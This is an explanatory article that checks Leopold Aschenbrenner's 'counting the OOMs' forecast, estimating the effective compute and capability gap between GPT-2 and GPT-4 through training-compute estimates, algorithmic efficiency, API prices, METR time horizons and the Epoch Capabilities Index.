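# Projecting the next jump in AI capability by counting orders of magnitude of effective compute

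## The argument and the terms it uses

Counting orders of magnitude is a method of forecasting progress in artificial intelligence. The forecaster works out how much the resources behind the leading AI models grew over some past period and how much the models improved in that time, then infers that the same growth would bring the same improvement again. An order of magnitude, abbreviated as OOM, is a tenfold increase.

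The phrase "counting the OOMs" (orders of magnitude) comes from *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner released in June 2024. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team and had since founded an investment firm focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). He says he relied on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip. The first essay, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, compares OpenAI's language models GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-4 (2023). He estimates that about five OOMs of growth separated them, and he expects about five more by the end of 2027. He thinks that could be enough for models to do the work of an AI researcher.

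### Compute, loss and the phases of training

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers and a fixed procedure that uses them to guess what comes next in a text. During training, a computer feeds text to the model, compares each guess with what actually followed, and shifts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. This arithmetic is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A model's physical training compute is the number of FLOP used to train it. By default, the count includes the final training run but not the experiments that came before it.

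Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates in *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* that GPT-4 took around 2e25 FLOP (a 2 followed by 25 zeros) to train. Because these totals grow by multiplication, OOMs are a convenient way to track them. A hundredfold increase is two OOMs, and an increase of about 3.2x is half an OOM. When two factors multiply, their OOMs add, so a 10x increase and a 100x increase together make 1 + 2 = 3 OOMs.

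Loss is a model's average error in predicting the next piece of text. It is low when the model gives a high probability to the text that actually comes next. A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to many training runs to relate loss to compute, model size or the amount of data. Under the law for compute, each tenfold increase in compute reduces loss by about the same proportion. The law predicts only loss, so it does not establish whether each reduction improves the model's capabilities as much as the last one did.

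Developers train a model in phases. In the first, a large phase called pre-training, the model learns to predict text, much of it from the internet. This produces a base model, which has learned a great deal but is awkward to use. The later phases, called post-training, train the model to answer, reason and act. One common technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. The second International AI Safety Report (2026) found that gains in general-purpose AI increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training.

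Aschenbrenner uses the term "unhobbling" for any gain that releases abilities a base model already has. Such gains can come from post-training, but also from letting the model work through a problem step by step before it answers, giving it a web browser, or wrapping it in software that makes it plan, try and check (known as scaffolding). He cites results from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, on a set of tasks that require a model to act on its own. The GPT-4 base model completed 5% of them. The version that OpenAI released after post-training completed 20%, and by mid-2024 better post-training, tools and scaffolding had raised the figure to nearly 40% with the same base model. He judges such gains to be roughly as large as those from compute or algorithms, but finds them hard to measure on the same scale, so he describes them without including them in his count.

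### Effective compute

Algorithmic efficiency improves when better methods let a developer reach the same level of performance with less physical compute. Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date.

Suppose a lab trained a model last year. This year it has ten times as many chips and runs them for just as long, so it uses ten times the FLOP. Its researchers have also found a method that needs a third of the compute for the same result. The new run's effective compute is 10 × 3 = 30 times last year's, because the old method would have needed thirty times last year's compute to produce an equally good model. That is a gain of 1 plus about 0.5 OOMs, or about 1.5.

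Most estimates of "algorithmic" progress also include gains from better data, since a lab that filters its training text better needs less compute to reach a given level of capability. Epoch AI, in a newsletter on progress in AI software, explains the multiplication with a graph of capability against training compute. An old method and a new one each give a rising line, with the new line further to the left, and the horizontal distance between them is the efficiency gain. If the lines are parallel, the gain is the same at every scale and one number describes it, but otherwise it depends on how much compute the lab has. The newsletter describes the parallel lines as an oversimplification.

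*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), from OpenAI, contains an early version of the calculation. Hernandez and Brown found that by 2019 a network could match the accuracy of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, on a standard set of photographs with 44 times less compute. The compute in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and efficiency on their measure had grown 25-fold over the same years, so they multiplied the two and got a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute (in OOMs, 5.5 plus 1.4). They imagined scaling up the models of 2012, with more data and some tuning but no cleverer methods, until they matched those of 2018, and asked how much more compute this would take than training the 2018 models did. They described this part of the paper as more speculative than the rest and declined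 to predict whether any of the trends would continue.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023) cited tenfold yearly growth in the compute of the largest models, together with the scaling laws, as grounds for expecting rapid progress to continue. That same month, Tom Davidson, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, presented a draft report on how fast AI might go from partial to full automation of cognitive work, according to GovAI's *Tom Davidson on What a Compute-centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. Davidson measured the distance to full automation in effective compute. Aschenbrenner later adopted this unit for his own forecast and added a yardstick that anyone who had used the models could picture (the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4) and a date for the next step of that size.

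### The argument in steps

Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected two months after the essays appeared that their claims about AGI rest on assumptions that need further scrutiny. It helps to have the assumptions separately. Numbered (the numbering is not Aschenbrenner's), the argument of *From GPT-4 to AGI* runs:

1. The physical compute used to train frontier models grows by about 0.5 OOM a year, or a little over threefold.
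2. Algorithmic efficiency also grows by about 0.5 OOM a year.
3. The two multiply, so effective compute grows by about 1 OOM a year.
4. Each OOM of effective compute brings a comparable gain in capability.
5. From GPT-2 to GPT-4, effective compute grew by 4.5 to 6 OOMs.
6. From GPT-4 to the end of 2027 it will grow by another 3 to 6 OOMs, with a best guess of about 5.
7. So the end of 2027 should bring a second jump in capability of the same size as the first.
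8. A jump of that size from GPT-4 plausibly reaches systems that can do the work of an AI researcher or engineer.

The growth rates are empirical, and anyone with the data can dispute them. The argument depends more on the claim that each OOM brings a comparable gain, and Aschenbrenner's wording of that claim is weaker than his conclusion requires. He writes that models "predictably, reliably get better" with each OOM. Models could do that and still gain less from each OOM than from the one before, in which case five more OOMs would not produce another jump of the same size. He supports the claim by arguing that benchmark performance, like loss, follows steady trends when plotted on the right scale. He cites coding problems on which OpenAI showed such a trend over six OOMs of compute.

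Aschenbrenner reaches the final step, the automated researcher, by analogy; the OOM count does not establish when a model could do an AI researcher's job. He argues that GPT-2 was something like a preschooler and GPT-4 something like a smart high-schooler, so an equal step from there likely leads to models that outperform people with PhDs. He calls the comparison with human ages highly imperfect. He also relies on unhobbling to turn the chatbot into an agent that can work on a project alone for weeks. The job does seem to require such an agent, but this makes his conclusion depend on a source of progress that he has not counted.

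He uses "AGI" to mean a system that could fully do his job or his friends' jobs, meaning the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He also expects such systems to do basically all work that people can do remotely. Automating AI research matters more to his argument, because he thinks automated researchers would soon remove any remaining obstacles to automating everything else.

### Checking the sum

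Aschenbrenner builds both totals from two parts. In OOMs:

| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 3.5 to 4 | 2 to 3 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 (best guess 2) |
| Total | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6 (best guess about 5) |

The ranges add up correctly, but the best guess of "about 5" OOMs is a little generous. Two to three OOMs of compute plus two of algorithms make 4 to 5, so his guess is at the top of that range. Reaching 5 requires the third OOM of compute, which he considers plausible, whereas he considers the first two very likely.

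The calendar is kinder to him. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and from then to the end of December 2027 is 4.8 years, which at 1 OOM a year makes 4.8 OOMs. But he describes the period as four years, and four years at that rate make 4. The difference between 4 and 5 is a factor of ten: a 10,000-fold increase in one case and 100,000-fold in the other. He has the larger figure in mind when he illustrates the total. If GPT-4 took three months to train, he says, a leading lab in 2027 could train its equal in a minute. Three months are about 130,000 minutes, or 5.1 OOMs. With 4 OOMs the same run would take 13 minutes. (He adds that this ignores the difficulty of spreading one training run over so many chips.)

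The second jump matches the first if effective compute grows by 5 OOMs, which is within the range of 4.5 to 6 OOMs for the first jump. Growth of 4 OOMs falls short, and growth of 3 OOMs, the low end of his forecast, falls short by at least 1.5 OOMs, or a factor of about thirty. His forecast therefore includes outcomes in which effective compute keeps growing and each OOM adds as much capability as before, but an equal jump does not occur by the end of 2027.

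Physical compute supplied most of the first jump, partly because GPT-3 was an unusually quick scale-up from GPT-2, as Aschenbrenner acknowledges. He expects algorithms to supply two of the four or five OOMs in the second jump. Doubts about the estimates of algorithmic efficiency therefore weaken his forecast more than his account of the past.

### How sure he is

Aschenbrenner says that the error bars are large. The risk he discusses most is what he calls the data wall. Developers are running out of internet text to train on, and he sees "a very real chance" that progress stalls as a result, though he guesses that the labs will find a way around it. Unhobbling might also go less far than he hopes and leave the world with expert chatbots instead of expert co-workers, or the long trends might break. A breakthrough could also bring AGI before 2027.

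He attaches no probability to any of this, and the strength of his claim varies. Near the start of the essay, he calls it "strikingly plausible" that models will do an AI researcher's work by 2027. Towards the end, he writes that "we are on course for AGI by 2027". In an addendum, he allows that people can reasonably disagree about the median date and argues only that the single most likely year should be late in this decade. The weaker statements fit his numbers better, because a range of 3 to 6 OOMs is a thousandfold spread in effective compute, and it is also uncertain how much capability each OOM adds.

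Epoch AI also used the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 for comparison, but counted raw training compute instead of effective compute. In a study published on August 20, eleven weeks after Aschenbrenner's essays, Sevilla and colleagues (2024) concluded that training runs of 2e29 FLOP would likely be feasible by 2030. Such a run would use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4, which by their figures used 10,000 times as much as GPT-2. They wrote that if developers are willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars and carry out training at this scale, the decade might end with advances as drastic as those between the two models.

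Epoch's four OOMs count only physical compute, not gains from better methods. Aschenbrenner expects only two or three OOMs of physical compute by the end of 2027, so under Epoch's count his second jump would still be one or two OOMs short at that point. His projection makes up the difference with algorithmic gains.

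## How much effective compute separated GPT-2 from GPT-4

Physical compute makes up most of the 4.5 to 6 OOMs that Aschenbrenner counts between GPT-2 and GPT-4. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model, so he took his estimates of physical compute from Epoch AI. Epoch AI's list of models above 1e25 FLOP gives 2.1e25 FLOP for GPT-4. *Compute-intensive models*, a table from Epoch AI's database, gives the same figure with a 90% interval of 8.2e24 to 4.4e25, nearly the same range as in Aschenbrenner's essay.

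| Model | FLOP in *From GPT-4 to AGI* | FLOP for comparison | Basis of the comparison figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 4e21 | about 2e21 | Implied by the 10,000-fold ratio in Sevilla and colleagues |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3e23 | 3.15e23 | Parameters and tokens |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 8e24 to 4e25 | 2.1e25 | Epoch AI, from chips and training time |

### How to estimate training compute

If the developer has published enough about a model, an estimator can count the operations used to train it. For language models, the usual formula, given in Epoch AI's *Estimation*, is 6 × parameters × tokens × passes over the data. Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and a token is a word or a piece of one. To process one token, the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more, for a total of 6.

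GPT-3's training compute is the easiest to calculate. The model has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × 1.75e11 × 3e11 = 3.15e23 FLOP.

GPT-2's training compute is harder to estimate because OpenAI reported the size of the training text, 40 GB, but not the number of passes. The largest version has 1.5 billion parameters. Thomas (2026), in *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?*, converts the text to about 10 billion tokens. Using data from someone else's attempt to reproduce the model, he calculates about 42 passes, though he calls these numbers shaky. They give 6 × 1.5e9 × 1e10 × 42 = 3.8e21 FLOP, close to the essay's figure. Half as many passes would give 1.9e21 FLOP, close to the lower figure in the table.

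OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's parameter or token counts, so Epoch AI estimates its training compute from the hardware instead. It multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the peak speed of each chip, and utilization, which is the share of peak speed that the chips actually reach. Utilization is typically 30 to 50% in large training runs. According to unconfirmed reports, OpenAI used 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for about 95 days. Each can do at most 3.12e14 FLOP a second, so together they could have done at most 6.4e25 FLOP in that time. A utilization of one third gives 2.1e25 FLOP, and 50% would give 3.2e25.

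Errors in utilization matter less than errors in the reports. Epoch AI names GPT-4 as an example of a "speculative" estimate, a category with a 90% range of about 31x in each direction. The interval for GPT-4 is much narrower, from a factor of 2.6 below the estimate to a factor of 2.1 above it. An interval that narrow is reasonable only if the reports are about right on the number of chips and the length of the run.

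Epoch AI's compute estimate for GPT-4 at least does not depend on how well the model performs. For some other models, Epoch AI infers training compute from benchmark scores, so using those figures to show how performance depends on compute would be circular. That method was also off by a factor of 2.2 on average when checked against models with known compute.

### The physical ratio

Dividing 2.1e25 by 4e21 gives 5,250, or 3.7 OOMs. Aschenbrenner's range is 3,000x to 10,000x. The top of that range follows from his table, but the bottom should be 8e24 ÷ 4e21 = 2,000x, or 3.3 OOMs. Rounding probably explains the difference. In his figures, GPT-3 is 1.9 OOMs above GPT-2, which he rounds to 2, and GPT-4 is at least 1.4 OOMs above GPT-3, which he rounds to 1.5.

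If GPT-2 took only 2e21 FLOP, the central ratio rises to about 10,000x (4 OOMs), and the top of Epoch AI's interval for GPT-4 gives 22,000x (4.3 OOMs). A fair range for the growth in physical compute is therefore 3.3 to 4.3 OOMs, wider than Aschenbrenner's 3.5 to 4.

The raw ratio may also understate the gap, because GPT-2 saw the same text many times. When Thomas trained small replicas, a second pass over the same text helped almost as much as an equal amount of new text. But Aschenbrenner cites research in which the returns from repetition fall quickly towards zero after 16 passes. If GPT-2 really made 42 passes, more than half of its compute may have added very little, and a developer could have trained an equally good model with perhaps 0.4 OOM less compute.

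### The algorithmic part

Aschenbrenner estimates how much more efficient GPT-4's methods were than GPT-2's by applying a general trend of 0.5 OOM a year, rather than by measuring the gain directly. The two models were released four years apart, which gives 2 OOMs. He then shortens the period because GPT-3 was essentially GPT-2's method on a larger scale and because OpenAI has said that GPT-4's pre-training ended in 2022. That leaves closer to two years of progress, or 1 OOM, which he calls a conservative lower bound.

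The 1 to 2 OOMs come from the trend, so the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 isn't independent evidence for it. Known improvements do suggest that the amount is plausible. Aschenbrenner credits a better division of compute between parameters and text, which DeepMind published in its 2022 study of the Chinchilla model, with a saving of at least 3x at GPT-3's scale. He also cites a comparison in which published changes to GPT-3's design and training recipe together saved 6x, at least in small models. If the two savings multiply and the second holds at scale, the combined saving is 18x, or about 1.3 OOMs. The mixture-of-experts design, in which only some of the model's parameters work on each token, may also have contributed.

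An independent tally from early 2024 went through the improvements in this way and got a larger central estimate, that OpenAI could by then match GPT-3 with about 170 times fewer FLOP (2.2 OOMs). It estimated that physical compute grew 68x (1.8 OOMs) from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so efficiency had improved by at least as much as compute had grown. But the 170x is an estimate for early 2024, well over a year after GPT-4's pre-training ended, and some of the methods may have come too late for GPT-4. It also includes a guess of 1.5x to 13x for techniques OpenAI had not published. The tally is compatible with Aschenbrenner's 1 to 2 OOMs but does not narrow that range much.

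### The check from prices

Aschenbrenner also tries to infer the algorithmic gain from what OpenAI charged. At release, GPT-3 cost $60 per million tokens. GPT-4 cost $30 per million tokens of input and $60 per million tokens of output, so the price was about the same for a far better model. His inference runs as follows:

1. According to the Chinchilla study, a developer with more training compute should increase parameters and text in equal proportion. Compute is proportional to their product, so parameters grow with the square root of compute. If compute grows by 4 OOMs, parameters grow by 2.
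2. The cost of running a model is roughly proportional to its parameters. With the old methods, a gain of 4 OOMs in effective compute would therefore have made GPT-4 a hundred times as expensive to run as GPT-3.
3. The price hardly changed, so better methods must have cancelled those 2 OOMs, which is half of the total gain.

Physical compute grew by 1.5 to 2 OOMs between GPT-3 and GPT-4. On this reasoning, algorithms would have contributed as much, which is in the upper half of his range for algorithmic gains.

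He calls the calculation "very naive" and gives two reasons. Some improvements make a model cheaper to run without making it cheaper to train, and some make it cheaper to train without reducing its parameters. The second problem is serious, because the answer of one half holds only if better methods save parameters and no text. Suppose instead that they save both in equal proportion. An algorithmic gain of 2 OOMs then removes only 1 OOM of parameters, and GPT-4 should have cost ten times as much to run as GPT-3. (Prices also depend on profit margins and on the cost of chips, both of which can change without any algorithmic progress.)

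GPT-3 was also far too large for the amount of text it was trained on. The Chinchilla study's rule of thumb, according to Thomas, is about 20 tokens per parameter, and GPT-3 had fewer than two. The rule gives about 51 billion parameters for GPT-3's compute, instead of 175 billion, and about 420 billion for GPT-4's 2.1e25 FLOP, only 2.4 times GPT-3's actual size. So even if researchers had learned nothing after 2020 except how to divide compute between parameters and text, GPT-4 would have cost only moderately more to run than GPT-3. Aschenbrenner estimates that this lesson was worth about half an OOM at GPT-3's scale, and the steady price is weak evidence for the remaining 1 to 1.5 OOMs.

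The available evidence on GPT-4's size fits this explanation. *Compute-intensive models* includes an unconfirmed report that GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens, counting repeats. With 2.1e25 FLOP of training compute, that implies GPT-4 used about 270 billion parameters per token, 1.5 times as many as GPT-3. OpenAI seems to have used most of the extra compute to train on more text, which doesn't increase the compute needed to run the finished model.

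The trend and the list of improvements therefore support the estimate of 1 to 2 OOMs from algorithmic progress better than prices do. Adding this to the rise of 3.3 to 4.3 OOMs in physical compute gives 4.3 to 6.3 OOMs of effective compute. Aschenbrenner's range of 4.5 to 6 is a little narrow, but his round figure of five is close to the middle of both ranges.

### What cannot happen again

GPT-2 was a small experiment even by the standards of 2019. Willison (2026) quotes a note by Andrej Karpathy, the former Tesla AI director, saying that OpenAI trained it in a week on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for about $43,000. Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672* puts the cost of GPT-4 at $100 million. The two figures may not cover the same expenses, but the ratio is about 2,300x, or 3.4 OOMs. Most of the rise in physical compute thus came from spending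 more money. Another increase of that size would raise the cost of a training run to $230 billion.

Much larger training runs were already possible when OpenAI trained GPT-2. Epoch AI records that DeepMind used more than 1e23 FLOP for each of two Go-playing programs it published in 2017, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. That is at least 25 times the essay's figure for GPT-2. At least 1.4 of the 1.9 OOMs of compute that OpenAI added for GPT-3 in 2020 therefore only brought its language models level with what DeepMind had used three years before. Aschenbrenner calls this an overhang, meaning that the computers existed but nobody had yet used so many of them to train a language model. He says that OpenAI needed a new and much bigger cluster for GPT-4, and he expects the same of every later model.

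Part of the algorithmic gain was also a one-off. GPT-3 had too many parameters for the amount of text it was trained on, a mistake developers could correct only once. Models that already follow the Chinchilla rule, or train on even more text than it recommends, cannot gain the same 3x again.

The jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 is still a fair measure of what five OOMs can do, since GPT-4 did receive thousands of times more compute, but the overhang makes the four years between the models a poor guide to how long five OOMs take. At Aschenbrenner's long-run rate of 0.5 OOM a year, the central estimate of 3.7 OOMs of growth in physical compute would have taken more than seven years. His forecast of 2 to 3 OOMs of physical compute by the end of 2027 already accounts for this, because it assumes bigger clusters and no second overhang.

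## How much capability separated GPT-2 from GPT-4

Forecasting a second jump "of the same size" requires measuring the first in ability as well as compute. Aschenbrenner measures ability in school ages. The main alternatives are scores on a single test, the length of task a model can complete, and an index that combines many tests. Of these alternatives, only task length has published figures for both GPT-2 and GPT-4.

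### School ages

In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner compares GPT-2 to a preschooler. It could write a few plausible sentences in a row and sometimes answer simple factual questions, but it could barely count to five. Its summaries of articles were only slightly better than three sentences picked at random from the article, and the best of ten attempts at writing about the Civil War was a half-coherent paragraph. He compares GPT-3 to an elementary schooler because it stayed coherent over several paragraphs, corrected grammar, did very basic arithmetic and wrote simple marketing copy. He compares GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler because it could write and debug fairly complicated code, solve hard problems from school mathematics competitions, and outscore the vast majority of high-school students on exams such as the SAT.

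He concedes that the analogy is imperfect. He describes GPT-4 as much better than smart high-schoolers at some tasks and unable to do others, and he expects unhobbling to close most of the gaps.

This unevenness makes it hard to assign a model a single age. On MATH, a set of competition problems, GPT-4 scored 42.5% before its release, about the same as a computer science PhD student who did not especially like mathematics (40%). *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, 2025) tested a late-2023 version of GPT-4 on practical computer tasks. In 12 of the 31 failed attempts that the researchers sorted by cause, the model kept repeating an action that had already failed, which makes it look much younger than a high-schooler.

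An exam score is a better guide to a student's other abilities than to a language model's. A student who does well on a physics exam can usually also keep to a plan and notice when something has gone wrong. A language model learns from far more textbooks and worked answers than any student reads, so it can score well on the exam and still be much weaker at those other things. Aschenbrenner says that the labs keep exam questions out of the training data. That rules out memorised answers, but a model can still be much better at exams than at the work they are supposed to predict.

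He reports exam results as percentiles, which are also a poor measure of how far apart two models are in capability. GPT-4 often scored near the top of the human range on exams where GPT-3.5, less than a year older, scored well below the median. Many people score near the middle, so a moderate improvement there moves a model past a large share of them. Percentiles therefore make a large part of a four-year rise appear to have happened in its last year.

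School years aren't equal steps in ability either. The models covered the 14 years from age 4 to age 18 in four years, which roughly fits Aschenbrenner's remark that AI progresses at about three times the pace of child development. Another four years at that pace would take them to age 30. A 30-year-old may well have a PhD, but has gained much less general ability since 18 than between 4 and 18. Age also stops tracking ability in adulthood, so it cannot describe a model that outperforms the best experts, which is what he expects from the second jump.

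### Scores on a single test

GPT-4 scored much higher than GPT-3 on two well-known benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* reports a rise from 44% to 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and from 0% to 67% on HumanEval, a test of short programming problems. Neither comparison includes GPT-2.

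The size of the MMLU gain depends on how it is measured. The share of correct answers roughly doubled, while the share of wrong answers fell by a factor of four, from 56% to 14%. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, and the margin above that more than tripled, from 19 points to 61. The HumanEval gain can't be expressed as a ratio because the starting score was zero. Percentage points are no better, because, as Epoch AI notes, going from 90% to 95% is arguably harder than going from 50% to 55%.

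A more basic problem is that each test measures only a limited range of ability. If every question is too hard, weak and very weak models both score zero. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) gives the example of GPT-2 and its predecessor, which would both get 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was substantially more capable. If the questions are too easy, good and excellent models both score close to 100%. A test with questions GPT-2 can answer is therefore likely to be almost trivial for GPT-4, and the gap between their scores will understate the gap in capability.

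Because of the same limit, no later model could repeat the 42-point rise from GPT-3 to GPT-4 on MMLU, where GPT-4 left only 14 points to gain. Forecasters can switch to a harder test, but then they cannot measure the two jumps in the same unit. The choice of test also affects how large a jump appears. When Epoch AI compared successive GPT models, it looked for widely cited benchmarks on which the earlier model had struggled. That is a reasonable way to capture the progress people noticed at the time, but it favours tests with room for improvement.

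### Time horizon

METR's time horizon measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length means the time a skilled person needs. METR would expect a model with a 50% time horizon of one hour to succeed half the time on tasks that take such a person an hour. The model itself may work for much less time, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading the figure as how long the model can run on its own.

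Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks. Of these, 66 are single steps from software work that take 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password. Another 97, from a set called HCAST, take between a minute and 30 hours, and seven are eight-hour problems in machine-learning research. The researchers timed people with relevant expertise on most of the tasks and estimated the rest. They then ran each model about eight times on each task and fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

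probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The curve crosses 50% when t equals h.

| Model | Success on tasks of 1–30 seconds | Success on HCAST tasks | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 40% | 0% (assumed) | about 2 seconds |
| GPT-3 (stand-in) | 65% | 0% | 9 seconds |
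| GPT-3.5 | 95% | 1% | 36 seconds |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 98% | 23% | 5.4 minutes |

GPT-4's horizon of 5.4 minutes, or 324 seconds, is 162 times GPT-2's horizon of 2 seconds. The GPT-2 figure is rounded, however. *AI Doubling Rate*, a page that reproduces METR's values, lists it as 2.4 seconds, which lowers the factor to 135, or about seven doublings (2.1 OOMs).

A newer value for GPT-4 is shorter. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the task set to 228 and revised GPT-4's horizon to 3.5 minutes, which divided by 2.4 seconds gives a factor of 88. But METR did not retest GPT-2 or GPT-3, because they would have needed major changes to the software that connects a model to its tools. The 88 therefore compares models on two different sets of tasks, and the 135 is the cleaner figure. (In March 2026 METR (2026) also corrected an error in the curve-fitting, but the correction mainly affected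 recent models.)

Both factors are rough. METR's 95% interval for GPT-4 on the original tasks runs from 2.5 to 10.3 minutes, which alone allows a factor of anywhere from about 60 to 260. METR (2026) notes that comparisons between models are somewhat more certain than the individual values, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts all the models' estimates in the same direction. This advantage is smaller when comparing GPT-2 with GPT-4, because GPT-2's horizon depends on the short tasks and GPT-4's depends mainly on the long ones.

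### How thin the data are at the level of seconds

GPT-2's horizon depends on 66 small tasks from five families. Some are multiple-choice questions that a model has a 25% chance of guessing correctly, but the fitted curve doesn't account for guessing. A model that knew the answers to 20% of four-option questions and guessed the rest would score 40%, which is what GPT-2 scored across the short tasks. Guessing explains less of GPT-2's score than this example suggests, because not all the tasks are multiple choice. Kwa and colleagues say that guessing affects only the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3 and makes no meaningful difference to their results. But their main result is a six-year trend, and an error in GPT-2's horizon would have a larger effect on a comparison between GPT-2 and one other model.

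The researchers did not run GPT-2 on the longer tasks because it could not take in enough text at once to work with their software. They recorded its scores as zero, a safe assumption because davinci-002, their stand-in for GPT-3, also scored zero. They used davinci-002 because OpenAI no longer offered the original GPT-3. OpenAI describes the two models as equivalent.

Few tasks also fall between the short set and the long one. GPT-3.5 completed 95% of the short tasks and 1% of the HCAST tasks. There are no tasks near its horizon of 36 seconds, so that number comes from the shape of the curve between the two groups. GPT-4's horizon has better support but is still close to the gap, since most HCAST tasks take more than four minutes.

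METR also timed the two groups of tasks differently. Its own staff did the short tasks, and the clock started only after they had read the general instructions. Outside contractors did the longer ones. A review of 50 recordings showed that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, the contractors spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Removing that share from GPT-4's 5.4 minutes would leave 1.4 to 4 minutes and reduce the factor from 135 to between 34 and 100.

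One check supports the early values. Kwa and colleagues fitted a trend to models from 2023 onwards without using the short tasks, extended it back to 2019, and found that it agreed with the trend from the full data. The short tasks are therefore unlikely to have made the estimate for GPT-2 wrong by a very large amount, but the error bars on the early trend are too wide to distinguish a factor of 60 from one of 200.

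These figures mainly describe software work. METR found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model uses a computer by looking at the screen. Some of the gain in time horizon also comes from unhobbling rather than growth in effective compute, because GPT-2 and the stand-in for GPT-3 were base models, whereas the GPT-4 that METR tested had been through post-training.

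### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI designed it to compare models even when they have no benchmark in common. Suppose an old model and a middling one both have scores on an easy benchmark, and the middling model and a new one both have scores on a hard benchmark. The middling model's two scores show how much harder the second benchmark is, so the index can place the old and new models on one scale.

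Ho and colleagues, who developed the method, assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply the score rises. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores together. The original paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, so for the published index, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

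The index omits GPT-2 and GPT-3 because Epoch AI excludes models released before 2023, which have too few benchmark scores. The nearest available comparison, between late-2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, covers only the last part of the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Epoch AI scores them at 118.2 and 126.0, respectively, with uncertainty ranges that just overlap.

Ho and colleagues fitted a formula that converts capability into time horizon, and running it backwards gives a rough score for GPT-2. The 135-fold rise in horizon becomes about 1.3 units on the paper's capability scale, where the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is 1.05. But this extends the formula well below the models in the paper's table of notable examples, the weakest of which is Claude 2.0. It also only restates METR's measurement in another unit, so it isn't independent evidence.

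Even for models within its range, equal differences on the index may not mean equal gains in ability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index with IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130, because the size of each step depends on the curve the statistician chose. Ho and colleagues suggest describing progress in "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jumps", but they acknowledge a related difficulty when they ask what anyone should expect a system two such jumps ahead to be able to do. The same difficulty applies to Aschenbrenner's yardstick.

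### What a second jump of the same size would be

Time horizon is the only one of these scales on which a second jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 has a numerical meaning. On the original tasks, another factor of 135 would raise GPT-4's time horizon from 5.4 minutes to about 12 hours. With the January 2026 value of 3.5 minutes and a factor of 88, it would rise to about 5 hours. The resulting model would complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person about 5 or 12 hours, depending on the estimate.

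That is well short of the agent Aschenbrenner describes, which can work on a problem independently for weeks. Two 40-hour weeks are nearly 900 times GPT-4's 5.4 minutes, so reaching them would take almost ten doublings instead of seven. The phrase "another jump from preschooler to high-schooler" is too vague to distinguish between seven doublings and ten.

Even here, "the same size" assumes that every doubling of the horizon counts equally. Kwa and colleagues have a good reason to count in doublings, since horizons have grown at a fairly steady exponential rate, but this does not establish that going from two seconds to four is as large an advance as going from four hours to eight. The jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was itself uneven on this scale. The horizon grew about fourfold from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although physical compute grew by a similar factor each time.

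## How fast physical training compute has grown

Aschenbrenner assumes that physical training compute grows by 0.5 OOM a year, or about 3.2x. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives a higher measured rate for frontier language models since 2020 of 5x a year, which is 0.7 OOM a year and a doubling every 5.2 months. The 90% interval is 4x to 6x, or 0.6 to 0.8 OOM, so even the low end is above Aschenbrenner's rate. Over the 4.8 years from GPT-4's release to the end of 2027, compute would grow by 2.4 OOMs at 0.5 OOM a year and by 3.4 OOMs at 0.7, a difference of almost a factor of ten.

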